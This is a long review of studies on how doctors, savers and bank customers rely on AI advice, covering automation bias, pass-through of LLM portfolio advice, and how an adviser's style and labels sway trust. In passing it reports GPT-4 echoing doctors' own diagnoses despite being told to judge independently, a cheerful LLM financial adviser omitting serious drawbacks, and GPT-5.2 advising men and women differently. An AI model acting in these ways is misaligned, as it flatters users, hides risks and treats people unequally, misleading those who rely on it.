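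A Chinese trial should give a more direct comparison with Oxford. According to its entry in Veeva's trial listing, laypeople are randomly assigned to use either a search engine or DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM. Each participant reads one of 48 short cases and gives a diagnosis and a level of urgency before and after using the assigned tool, according to Syfrah. The patients are again imaginary, but recording the first answer will let the researchers measure appropriate reliance, which the Oxford trial could not do.

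## Doctors using AI for diagnosis

Doctors who consult an AI have two advantages over the participants in the Oxford trial: they know which symptoms to mention, and they can often recognise a wrong answer. Experiments suggest that this expertise helps, but that doctors still reject much good advice and accept some bad advice.

### Earlier experiments

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to estimate the chance that chest X-rays showed particular abnormalities. Some X-rays came with an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both, and others came with neither. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five senior radiologists. The AI, an image classifier and not an LLM, was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved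 their own towards them but became no more accurate on average. The researchers concluded that radiologists showed *automation neglect*, meaning they gave the AI's evidence too little weight.

Other studies found the opposite fault, *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category of cancer suspicion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

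| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The table compares radiologists' accuracy after wrong suggestions with their accuracy after right ones, not their accuracy without any suggestion, so some of the drop may reflect how much the right suggestions helped.

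A smaller study from July 2026 avoids both problems. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. On cancers the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed they looked at these cases slightly less closely. On healthy cases the AI had wrongly flagged, however, they correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% unaided. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, so the study is evidence of how readers respond to misses, not of how common misses are.

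Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders scored each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

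Mistrust probably explains only part of that gap. The researchers used a prompt they had refined when testing GPT-4 alone, whereas the doctors wrote their own prompts, and 28% of the doctors had used an LLM once or never before. The 92% also comes from only three runs through the cases.

### When an LLM's advice contains errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from mid-2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

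Doctors offered unaltered ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors offered recommendations that contained errors in half of the cases. The gap was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect the other cases, they probably lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger still among doctors who read a wrong recommendation.

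No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It also doesn't show that they trusted ChatGPT too much in general, because the researchers made it wrong far more often than the doctors had reason to expect. But the planted errors were clinically significant, and the doctors often failed to catch them despite their medical knowledge and training in AI.

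### How doctors underuse and overuse the same tool

Like the saver with the pension tax questions, a doctor who can't tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones may reject much good advice and still accept some bad advice. A researcher who measured the doctor's overall reliance might say that she uses the AI too little, while one who looked only at cases where the AI was wrong would find automation bias.

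Agarwal and colleagues identified a second way for this to happen. The radiologists treated the AI's estimate as if it were independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' behaviour with a formula:

log odds after advice = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log odds before advice

The odds are the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI's evidence is how far its estimate moves the log odds from those for a typical patient. A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would give both terms a weight of 1, but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that added to her own.

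Suppose an abnormality occurs in 20% of patients. A radiologist estimates one patient's chance of having it at 30%, and the AI estimates it at 40%. If the AI's evidence is entirely new to her, she should raise her estimate to 53%. If the AI has only detected a shadow she has already considered, she should stay at 30%. The formula raises her estimate to 38%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

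This also helps explain why the AI made no difference on average. It improved radiologists' accuracy when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but reduced their accuracy when its estimate was uncertain. When the AI put the probability of an abnormality between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, although perfect reasoning would on average have lowered them. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit.

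How often doctors agree with an AI is a poor guide to how well they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI in clinical practice to detect blood clots in the lungs. Disagreements fell sharply after the AI was introduced and then levelled off, which could reflect either useful learning or automation bias. Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not, neither found one in 54% of follow-up scans. The AI may have been right the first time, but the clot could also have dissolved between the scans.

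Doctors might use AI more selectively if they could judge the quality of its reasoning. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 doctors to score and rank analyses of nine clinical cases, some written by LLMs and some by other doctors. Each analysis covered what to ask the patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment. The researchers combined the ratings into a *Perceived Capability Score* for each LLM and compared it with the model's results on standard medical tests. The score rose with test results, but the same improvement in test results raised it less when a model was already strong.

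One interpretation is that doctors struggle to tell strong models apart, which Lee and See would call low resolution. Xu and colleagues put more emphasis on the limits of the tests, which may miss qualities that doctors value in clinical reasoning. Their study can't show which explanation is right because a doctor's rating is not an independent measure of whether an analysis is correct. It also didn't test whether doctors would follow the better analyses and reject the worse ones.

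### Helping doctors use AI better

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors the same cases that Goh and colleagues had used, but changed how the doctors worked with GPT-4. A customised version analysed each case, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticised both its own diagnoses and the doctor's. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first and could then revise.

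Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who saw it second averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% after. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI. It had done about as well alone in the earlier trial, so a better model doesn't explain why doctors gained from it this time. But these doctors had more experience with LLMs than those in the earlier trial, and the second group may have gained partly from having another look at each case.

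The AI's analysis still misled some doctors. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it appeared. The researchers had told GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it seems not to have done so. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation is partly counting her own opinion twice. Nearly all participants said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. A doctor could keep the two opinions independent by writing down her answer first and not showing it to the AI until it has given its own.

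Training doctors in AI seems to help too, but they remain vulnerable when an LLM is wrong, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which summarises a series of trials. The trial in Pakistan illustrates this, since its participants had all taken the 20-hour course.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to direct doctors' attention to the AI's errors. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged across three LLMs from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations, although the true effect could plausibly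 be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial didn't test the traffic light and the general accuracy figure separately, but the traffic light seems more likely to have helped because it could show doctors which recommendations to check. The trial may overstate how well the method would work in practice, since other LLMs may spot an error planted by a researcher more easily than a natural one they would have made themselves.

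Dratsch has suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions and showing them the probability of each AI output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives some reason to doubt these measures, because radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and still misused them, and paying them for accuracy did not significantly change the results. Professional accountability may motivate doctors more than a bonus, but motivation alone doesn't help them work out how much of the AI's evidence is new. The form of an LLM's explanation may also matter, since *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most.

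### Dividing cases between doctors and AI

Agarwal and colleagues propose giving most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to both. They calculated from their experimental data that this would be best for most patients, given the AI's estimate for each case, the accuracy of each option and the cost of a radiologist's time. If radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own correctly, a radiologist using AI would be the best choice for many more patients. The argument for dividing the work therefore depends on how hard it is to correct radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence. The researchers have calculated the benefits but have not tested them in a hospital.

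The division also depends on the AI's own estimates, so if the AI confidently misses a cancer, the system may never send that patient to a doctor. A doctor who sees the AI's output may not be much of a safeguard either. The mammogram readers caught 39% of the cancers the AI had missed when they saw its output, compared with 71% when they worked unaided. A separate reading by a doctor who hasn't seen the AI's output would protect those patients better.

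In a 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor tends to make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their main evidence, a review of 106 experiments. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3, since superseded, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for twenty internal medicine doctors on a subset of those cases.

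Everett and colleagues' results suggest that adding a doctor doesn't have to worsen the AI's performance, though their doctors didn't beat the AI either. Written cases also favour the AI, because somebody has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, clinical history that the AI lacked made radiologists more accurate. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that nearly all of the essay's evidence comes from written or simulated cases, and that two of its four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The essay itself makes an exception for radiology, where its authors say AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

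Another obstacle to using AI without a doctor is that it is unclear who should be held responsible if it misses a cancer. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support doctors, not replace them. Regulation and liability rules are written for AI supervised by a human, and there is no payment category for care without a clinician. Requiring a doctor to approve every decision would settle who is accountable, but it would protect patients only if the doctor could catch the AI's mistakes.

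Doctors may also lose the skills they need to catch the AI's errors. Emanuel and his co-authors point to evidence that endoscopists became less proficient after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy. Those doctors were working with AI, so keeping a doctor involved in every case does not prevent the problem. Dividing cases between doctors and AI would let doctors keep practising unaided on their own patients. But they would see fewer of the kinds of cases the AI handles, and might be poorly prepared to take over if it failed.

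## Pension savers given an AI portfolio recommendation

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far an AI's advice changed the way 400 employees in South Korea chose to divide a pension between safe and risky funds. Researchers can measure this effect even though they have no standard for how a saver should divide her pension. For a doctor's reading of an X-ray, they can use the judgement of senior colleagues as the standard.

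Participants were aged 35 to 55 and had workplace pensions in which they chose the investments and bore the risk. Each divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility (how much a product's returns vary). They then saw an AI's portfolio beside their own and could revise their choice. A computer simulated how the portfolio would grow until the participant turned 60, and the result determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20).

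In spring 2024, the researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to see an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half a conservative one from GPT-4o. Both models have long been superseded. Participants knew only that the advice came from an AI, and half of each group also saw a short rationale for the recommendation. The aggressive portfolio put 60% of the money into products graded high risk or very high risk, compared with 20% for the conservative one. If past returns continued and the products' returns were unrelated to one another, the aggressive portfolio would earn 5.98% a year with a volatility of 9.58%, and the conservative one 2.85% with a volatility of 3.32%.

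Both models used the same product table, and neither portfolio was tailored to the person who saw it. A saver who asked one of these models herself might have received a different portfolio. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and only 16 for GPT-4o.

### Calculating pass-through

*Pass-through* is the share of the difference between two recommendations that shows up in people's final choices. Choi and colleagues first place each final portfolio on a line that runs from the conservative recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1). If C and A are the two recommendations and p is the saver's portfolio, then:

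position of p = (A − C) · (p − C) ÷ (A − C) · (A − C)

The dot means multiplying the two differences for each product and adding up the results. Pass-through is then a subtraction:

pass-through = average position of the aggressive group − average position of the conservative group

Suppose there are only two products, a share fund and a bond fund. The conservative recommendation (C) is 20% shares and 80% bonds, the aggressive one (A) is 70% shares and 30% bonds, and a saver ends up with a portfolio (p) of 40% shares and 60% bonds. A − C is (50, −50) and p − C is (20, −20), so her position is (1,000 + 1,000) ÷ (2,500 + 2,500) = 0.4, or 40% of the way from the conservative portfolio to the aggressive one.

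Suppose the aggressive group ends with an average of 55% in shares, a position of 0.7, and the conservative group with 35%, a position of 0.3. Pass-through is the difference between the two positions, 0.4. It would be 0 if everyone had ignored the advice and 1 if everyone had copied it.

With eleven products, a saver can also change her portfolio without changing her measured position. For example, she can move money between the two safest products, because the two recommendations differ by the same amount on both. Positions can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A saver who puts everything into the safest product is at −0.44, because even the conservative recommendation is riskier.

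The method doesn't need a control group that revises without advice, because although some people will change their portfolios just because somebody asks them to choose again, that should affect both groups equally and cancel out in the subtraction. Unlike the weight of advice, pass-through describes a whole group rather than any one person.

### What savers did with the advice

After adjusting for where each person started, pass-through was 37%, and the true figure is probably between 30% and 43%. The table shows how the aggressive group's final portfolios differed from the conservative group's.

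| Feature of the portfolio | Difference between recommendations | Difference between final portfolios | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| Share in high-risk or very-high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |
| Return per unit of risk | −0.07 | 0.01 | None detected |

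The last row is the *Sharpe ratio*, which divides a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment by its volatility. The advice changed how much risk people took but made no detectable difference to this ratio. Even so, if returns matched expectations, the extra 1.2 percentage points a year from taking more risk would leave a saver with roughly a quarter more after 20 years, though she would also face larger losses along the way. Whether savers moved towards more or less risk depended on which model the researchers had assigned to them.

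Most people partly followed the AI's advice. Overall, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation they had seen. On average, they went about halfway. They also made many changes that the AI had not suggested.

Pass-through was 41% with the rationale and 32% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an increase of about 22 points, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect.

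Moving only halfway towards a recommendation may be sensible when the adviser knows nothing about the person it is advising. There is less reason to hold back when a problem has a single right answer. Niszczota and Abbas (2023), in *GPT has become financially literate*, asked people to work out the monthly payment needed to reach a savings goal, then showed them an answer from GPT-3.5. The average weight of advice was 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the Korean savers when those who changed nothing are included. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Niszczota and Abbas's participants also overestimated the model, expecting it to score 79% on a financial literacy test when it scored 66%. GPT-4 scored 99% soon afterwards, so people who still expected 79% would have underestimated the newer model.

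Other advice without a single right answer has had less influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with a person, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. They may have had firmer views about charity than the Korean savers had about eleven unfamiliar funds.

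Of the Korean savers, 27% said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed it revised as much as other people, but they closed only about 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the rest. Overconfidence may have led them to discount the advice. But the researchers asked the question after the decision, so some people may have rated their portfolios highly to justify having kept them.

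### When a banker is involved

A loan is easier to judge than a pension because the borrower either repays it or doesn't. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank in autumn 2021 to test whether customers follow an AI more when a banker is involved. The AI, which was not an LLM, was trained on about a million past loans to predict whether a borrower would default. It was right about 73% of the time in earlier tests.

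The 130 customers in the analysis each decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten real loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. They made each decision twice, once before seeing advice and once after. At least one in ten customers received the payoff from a randomly chosen decision. One group saw the AI's advice. Another saw the advice that bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's assessment, and learned that a banker had worked with an AI to produce it. A third group saw the same advice as the second, but the researchers attributed it to a banker without mentioning the AI.

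Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The effect was clear only for the riskier loans. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with the banker and 68% without. Not mentioning the AI made no significant difference.

The AI's recommendations and the bankers' were equally accurate, each right on seven of the ten loans. In a follow-up experiment in 2024, 87 people online saw identical advice presented as coming from either source, and the researchers told both groups that it was right about 70% of the time. Those who thought a banker was involved still followed it about seven percentage points more often. Before they learned who their adviser was, participants had expected the AI to be right about 70% of the time and bankers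 to be right less often than that.

Higher perceived competence therefore doesn't explain the extra reliance. Yang and colleagues attribute it to *emotional trust*, a feeling of comfort with the adviser that mattered most to people who were unsure of their own decisions. The evidence for this mechanism is thinner than the evidence for the effect, since it rests on two survey items and a small sample. (The next section discusses how other features of an adviser affect trust.)

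Customers benefited from the extra reliance. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were 45% higher in the group with the banker than in the group with the AI alone. This estimate is based on the logarithm of payoffs, which gives extra weight to large losses, so it doesn't mean that customers took home 45% more euros on average. The benefit depended on the advice being good. A customer who follows advice because a banker reassures her has no more reason to reject it when it is wrong, and Yang and colleagues warn that a banker's involvement could lead people to rely too much on a poor system.

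### How good LLM financial advice is

Whether a saver should go further than halfway depends on how good the advice is. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested advice from GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in the pension experiment. The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people's lives from age 22, with realistic pay rises, job losses and market returns. Each year, they inserted a simulated person's age, income and savings into a request that a similar respondent had written, and the simulated person followed the model's advice.

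They compared the results with *life cycle theory*, the standard economic account of how people should spread spending and risk over their lives. Following the advice would move most people closer to the theory's broad principles. A third of the respondents owned no shares, but nearly everyone who followed the advice would own some, mostly in diversified funds. They would also hold a smaller proportion of shares as they aged beyond about 45. More than 20% of respondents in every age group had under $10,000 in financial assets, but virtually everyone in the simulation had more than that by the age of 30. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues collected portfolios from 32 LLMs for 64 investor profiles and found the advice generally suitable.

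GPT-5.2 did worse on the details. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, the model had them cut their spending by a similar proportion, even when their savings could cover the gap. In retirement, more than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4% of a person's assets, a common rule of thumb. It also rarely recommended rebalancing, so people's portfolios drifted with the market. According to the theory, the amount it recommended saving would suit only someone who cared more about spending next year than about spending now.

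Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the high savings target might be useful if people tend to fall short of the targets they receive. The Korean savers give this idea some support, since they went only about halfway toward the recommended portfolio, although they were choosing investments and not how much to save. If the idea is right, the quality of advice would depend partly on how closely people follow it, because advice that is too cautious for someone who follows it exactly could suit someone who follows half of it.

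The quality of the advice also depends on what people write. Respondents described their finances in an average of 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount. When the researchers supplied full details and asked for professional life cycle planning, the model smoothed spending better and used fewer rules of thumb, though it still didn't rebalance. A saver who omits her debts or job prospects gives the model incomplete information, like the Oxford participants who left out symptoms.

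The model also recommended more shares to men than to women. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women had written, and the other third came from adding a label such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests. A woman reading one reasonable-looking answer couldn't know that a man would have received a different one.

The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a more recent model. But the simulation assumes that people follow the model's advice, so it measures the effect of following the advice rather than of receiving it. The pension experiment does show how far people moved, but it can't show whether they should have.

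### Decisions without a single right answer

Benk and Sokol think that limitation reflects a problem with trust calibration itself. Their October 2026 paper, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, lists financial investment among the areas to which researchers have extended the idea without checking that it fits. They accept that calibration is useful for *small-world* problems, where a person knows her options, the possible outcomes and her own goals. But they object to using it for *large-world* problems, where she doesn't know some of these and perhaps can't.

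They object that calibration needs somebody who can say which answers are correct and a goal that stays the same. An AI's advice may change what a person wants, and so change the standard for judging the advice. Calibration also takes the question as given. Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees to shelter under when a storm arrives, and the hiker slips and is hurt. Nothing in the exchange had prompted the hiker to ask whether the shorter path was the right thing to look for.

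A saver can make the same mistake by asking how to divide her pension among eleven funds when it matters more whether she pays off a loan first or retires two years later. Choi and colleagues' participants couldn't raise such questions because the researchers had fixed the products, the information and the retirement age. Benk and Sokol argue that many experiments turn large-world problems into small-world ones in this way and leave out the hardest part of the decision.

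Decision theorists such as Guo and Hullman reply that researchers can score a choice without a right answer, provided they state what the person values and what she knows. Suppose a saver values a portfolio at its expected return minus a penalty for risk:

score = expected return − c × volatility² ÷ 100

The number c represents how much she dislikes risk. With the figures for the two recommendations, the scores are:

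| Saver | Aggressive portfolio | Conservative portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates risk (c = 2) | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Dislikes risk (c = 5) | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The first saver should prefer the aggressive portfolio and the second the conservative one. If the AI recommends the aggressive portfolio to both and both adopt it, only the second has relied on it too much. Choi and colleagues asked participants to rate their tolerance for risk from 0 to 10 but did not use the answers to work out which portfolio would suit each person. A future experiment could do this before showing any advice.

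No measure that leaves out the saver's preferences can replace this step. The Sharpe ratio can't, because its ranking of the two recommendations depends on how the products' returns are assumed to be correlated. If the returns are uncorrelated, the conservative recommendation has the better ratio, at 0.61 compared with 0.54. Choi and colleagues report that the order reverses if the returns have a correlation of 0.2, which makes the ratios about 0.39 for the conservative recommendation and 0.45 for the other. The product table gave no correlations, so participants could not have worked out which assumption was right.

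Benk and Sokol reply that the decision-theoretic framework works only because someone has already settled what the problem is. It takes c as known, but many savers have never thought about how much risk they can bear, and may form a view only while choosing. For the same reason, they think Hullman and colleagues' standard for calling a decision flawed excludes the decisions that matter most.

The rejoinder is persuasive about the pension decision as a whole, because no single figure could show that a saver trusts an AI exactly as much as she should on how to prepare for retirement. But parts of the decision do have right answers, including the tax rules, the fees and whether one portfolio beats another on both risk and return. Among participants, 27% claimed that their own portfolios were better on both, but only 3% had such a portfolio, so many of those who claimed it were wrong whatever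 they wanted from their pensions. The 3% rises to 6% if the products' returns are correlated, which hardly changes the conclusion.

Pass-through can also be used to detect mistakes when nobody knows the best portfolio. Suppose each saver has a best portfolio, given her goals and the product table. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the average best position on the line should be about the same in both groups. But the groups ended up 0.37 apart on average, so at least one group's average position must have been at least 0.18 away from its average best position. The advice may still have helped, since people could have started further away.

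This argument fails if the advice changed what people wanted. A saver who saw the aggressive portfolio might have decided that she could accept more risk, in which case the two groups no longer had the same goals. The experiment can't distinguish a saver who learned something about her own preferences from one who just moved towards the number on the screen. Asking about her goals before and after the advice would help, though a chatbot that asks those questions could also influence the answers.

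## How an adviser's manner, label and certificate change trust

The German bank customers in the previous section followed loan advice more often when they knew a banker had worked on it, even though the advice was equally accurate either way. People often rely on cues like this because they find it hard to judge medical or financial advice by its content.

### Judging advice by its content

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether members of the public could tell good medical answers from bad ones. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, which is long out of date, answer them too. Four doctors graded the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as accurate and the rest as inaccurate. In one of three experiments, each with about 100 people, 96 people rated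 a mixture of answers without knowing who or what wrote them.

| Participants' rating | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfying (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

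Participants trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers matters more for trust calibration, and participants rated the accurate ones only 0.2 points higher. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate answer would get a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

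One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A doctor on HealthTap said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know where the air comes from has no obvious reason to doubt GPT-3's answer.

The inaccurate answers may have been better than their category suggests. An answer counted as inaccurate even if one doctor called it accurate and the other three answered "maybe". The graders also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. In a further test, doctors who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate than HealthTap's, while ratings from doctors who didn't know showed no significant difference. The two groups were different people, so knowing the source may not fully explain why their ratings differed.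 HealthTap's answers were also a weak standard for comparison, since some were hurried and misspelt.

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, found a similar problem with investment advice. In late 2024 they recruited 64 people at a university and kept data from 60. Each participant played an investor with set preferences, such as regular dividends, and discussed four stocks with an adviser built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM. The participant then ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared this ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores. With four stocks and no ties, the measure they used (Spearman's correlation) is:

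score = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 10

Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. If the expert's order is A, B, C, D and the participant's is B, A, D, C, every stock is off by one place, so the score is 1 − 4 ÷ 10, or 0.6.

Half of the participants tried two versions of the adviser, one that knew nothing about the investor and one that first asked about the investor's preferences. Average scores were 0.11 with the uninformed adviser and 0.31 with the informed one. With the informed adviser, the score was 0.48 when the adviser had correctly understood more than half of the preferences and −0.23 when it had not, so a misinformed adviser seems to have steered people towards unsuitable stocks.

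Participants' trust barely reflected the difference between the two versions. On average, they rated both 5.69 out of 7 for knowledge of the stocks. When asked whether they felt content to rely on the adviser, they gave the uninformed version 5.10 and the informed one 5.24, a difference that could be due to chance. They did notice that the informed version provided more of the financial knowledge they needed.

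### How the adviser writes

People who can't judge an adviser's recommendations may judge how it talks instead. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this by telling 477 American adults that they were trying out a new AI health assistant, which then gave all of them false health information. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, gives the example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

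Half of the experiment's conditions used a more conversational assistant. It greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter as if typing, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the study. Participants found the false information more credible when this version gave it.

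The conversational manner made the assistant seem less like a cold machine that can't exercise judgement, and people who had less of this impression trusted the assistant more. The manner did not make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective.

The assistant's information in this experiment was always false, so its manner was no guide to quality. In other settings, memory of the conversation could be a sign of better advice, because a chatbot may use what a patient said ten minutes earlier. Small talk and simulated typing are not evidence that the advice is better.

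Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more sceptical. A visual cue alone had little effect, but people who clicked a button to check the information found it less credible. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to check, 61 did. Those who chose to check may have been more suspicious to begin with, although the researchers required another group to check. Because all the claims were false, we can't tell from this experiment whether checking would also have made people more confident in true claims.

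The remaining participants in the study by Takayanagi and colleagues compared two advisers with different personalities. The researchers instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and neurotic. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if personality had no effect.

| Measure | Extroverted | Conscientious | *p* |
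|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking (−1 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.26 | Not reported |
| Willing to use the adviser (1–7) | 5.46 | 4.88 | 0.005 |
| Adviser knows the stocks (1–7) | 6.08 | 5.96 | 0.54 |
| Content to rely on the adviser (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.04 | 0.60 |
| The same, if both advisers had understood the investor | 5.24 | 4.71 | 0.034 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude from the last row that people placed more emotional trust in the adviser that gave worse advice. The evidence is weak. The difference appears only in a subgroup, which seems from the reported averages to have had 17 people. The researchers also compared the personalities on seven questions, both for everyone and for the subgroup, so one result like this could easily arise by chance.

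It is also unclear whether the extroverted adviser gave worse guidance. The scores differ by 0.14, and swapping two adjacent stocks in a ranking usually changes the score by at least 0.2. The most certain result is that people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, even though they didn't think it knew more.

The conversations are more concerning than the scores. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that it emphasized an investment's strengths and overlooked serious drawbacks. The instruction about personality therefore changed the content of the advice. A company that tells its chatbot to be cheerful could end up with one that leaves out risks.

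### The same recommendation in three styles

To separate style from content, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, changed only how each recommendation was presented. They wrote eight scenarios about decisions such as paying off a credit card, buying travel insurance and investing for the long term. GPT-5.3 Instant answered each one in a neutral, impersonal style. The researchers then rewrote the answers by hand in two other styles, one like a certified financial planner's and one like a post in an online community.

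The 285 American participants each rated four answers. One group saw correct labels for the answers' style (AI, expert or online community), one saw wrong labels and one saw no labels. The table shows how much the expert style and the expert label shifted ratings, in standard deviations.

| Rating | Expert style compared with AI style | Expert label compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well reasoned and relevant | +0.33 | +0.19 |
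| Could mislead or cause financial harm | −0.25 | −0.17 (could be chance) |
| Source is knowledgeable | +0.14 | +0.23 |
| Overall quality | +0.21 | +0.25 |
| Trust | +0.19 | +0.18 (could be chance) |
| Would feel comfortable following it | +0.17 | +0.21 |

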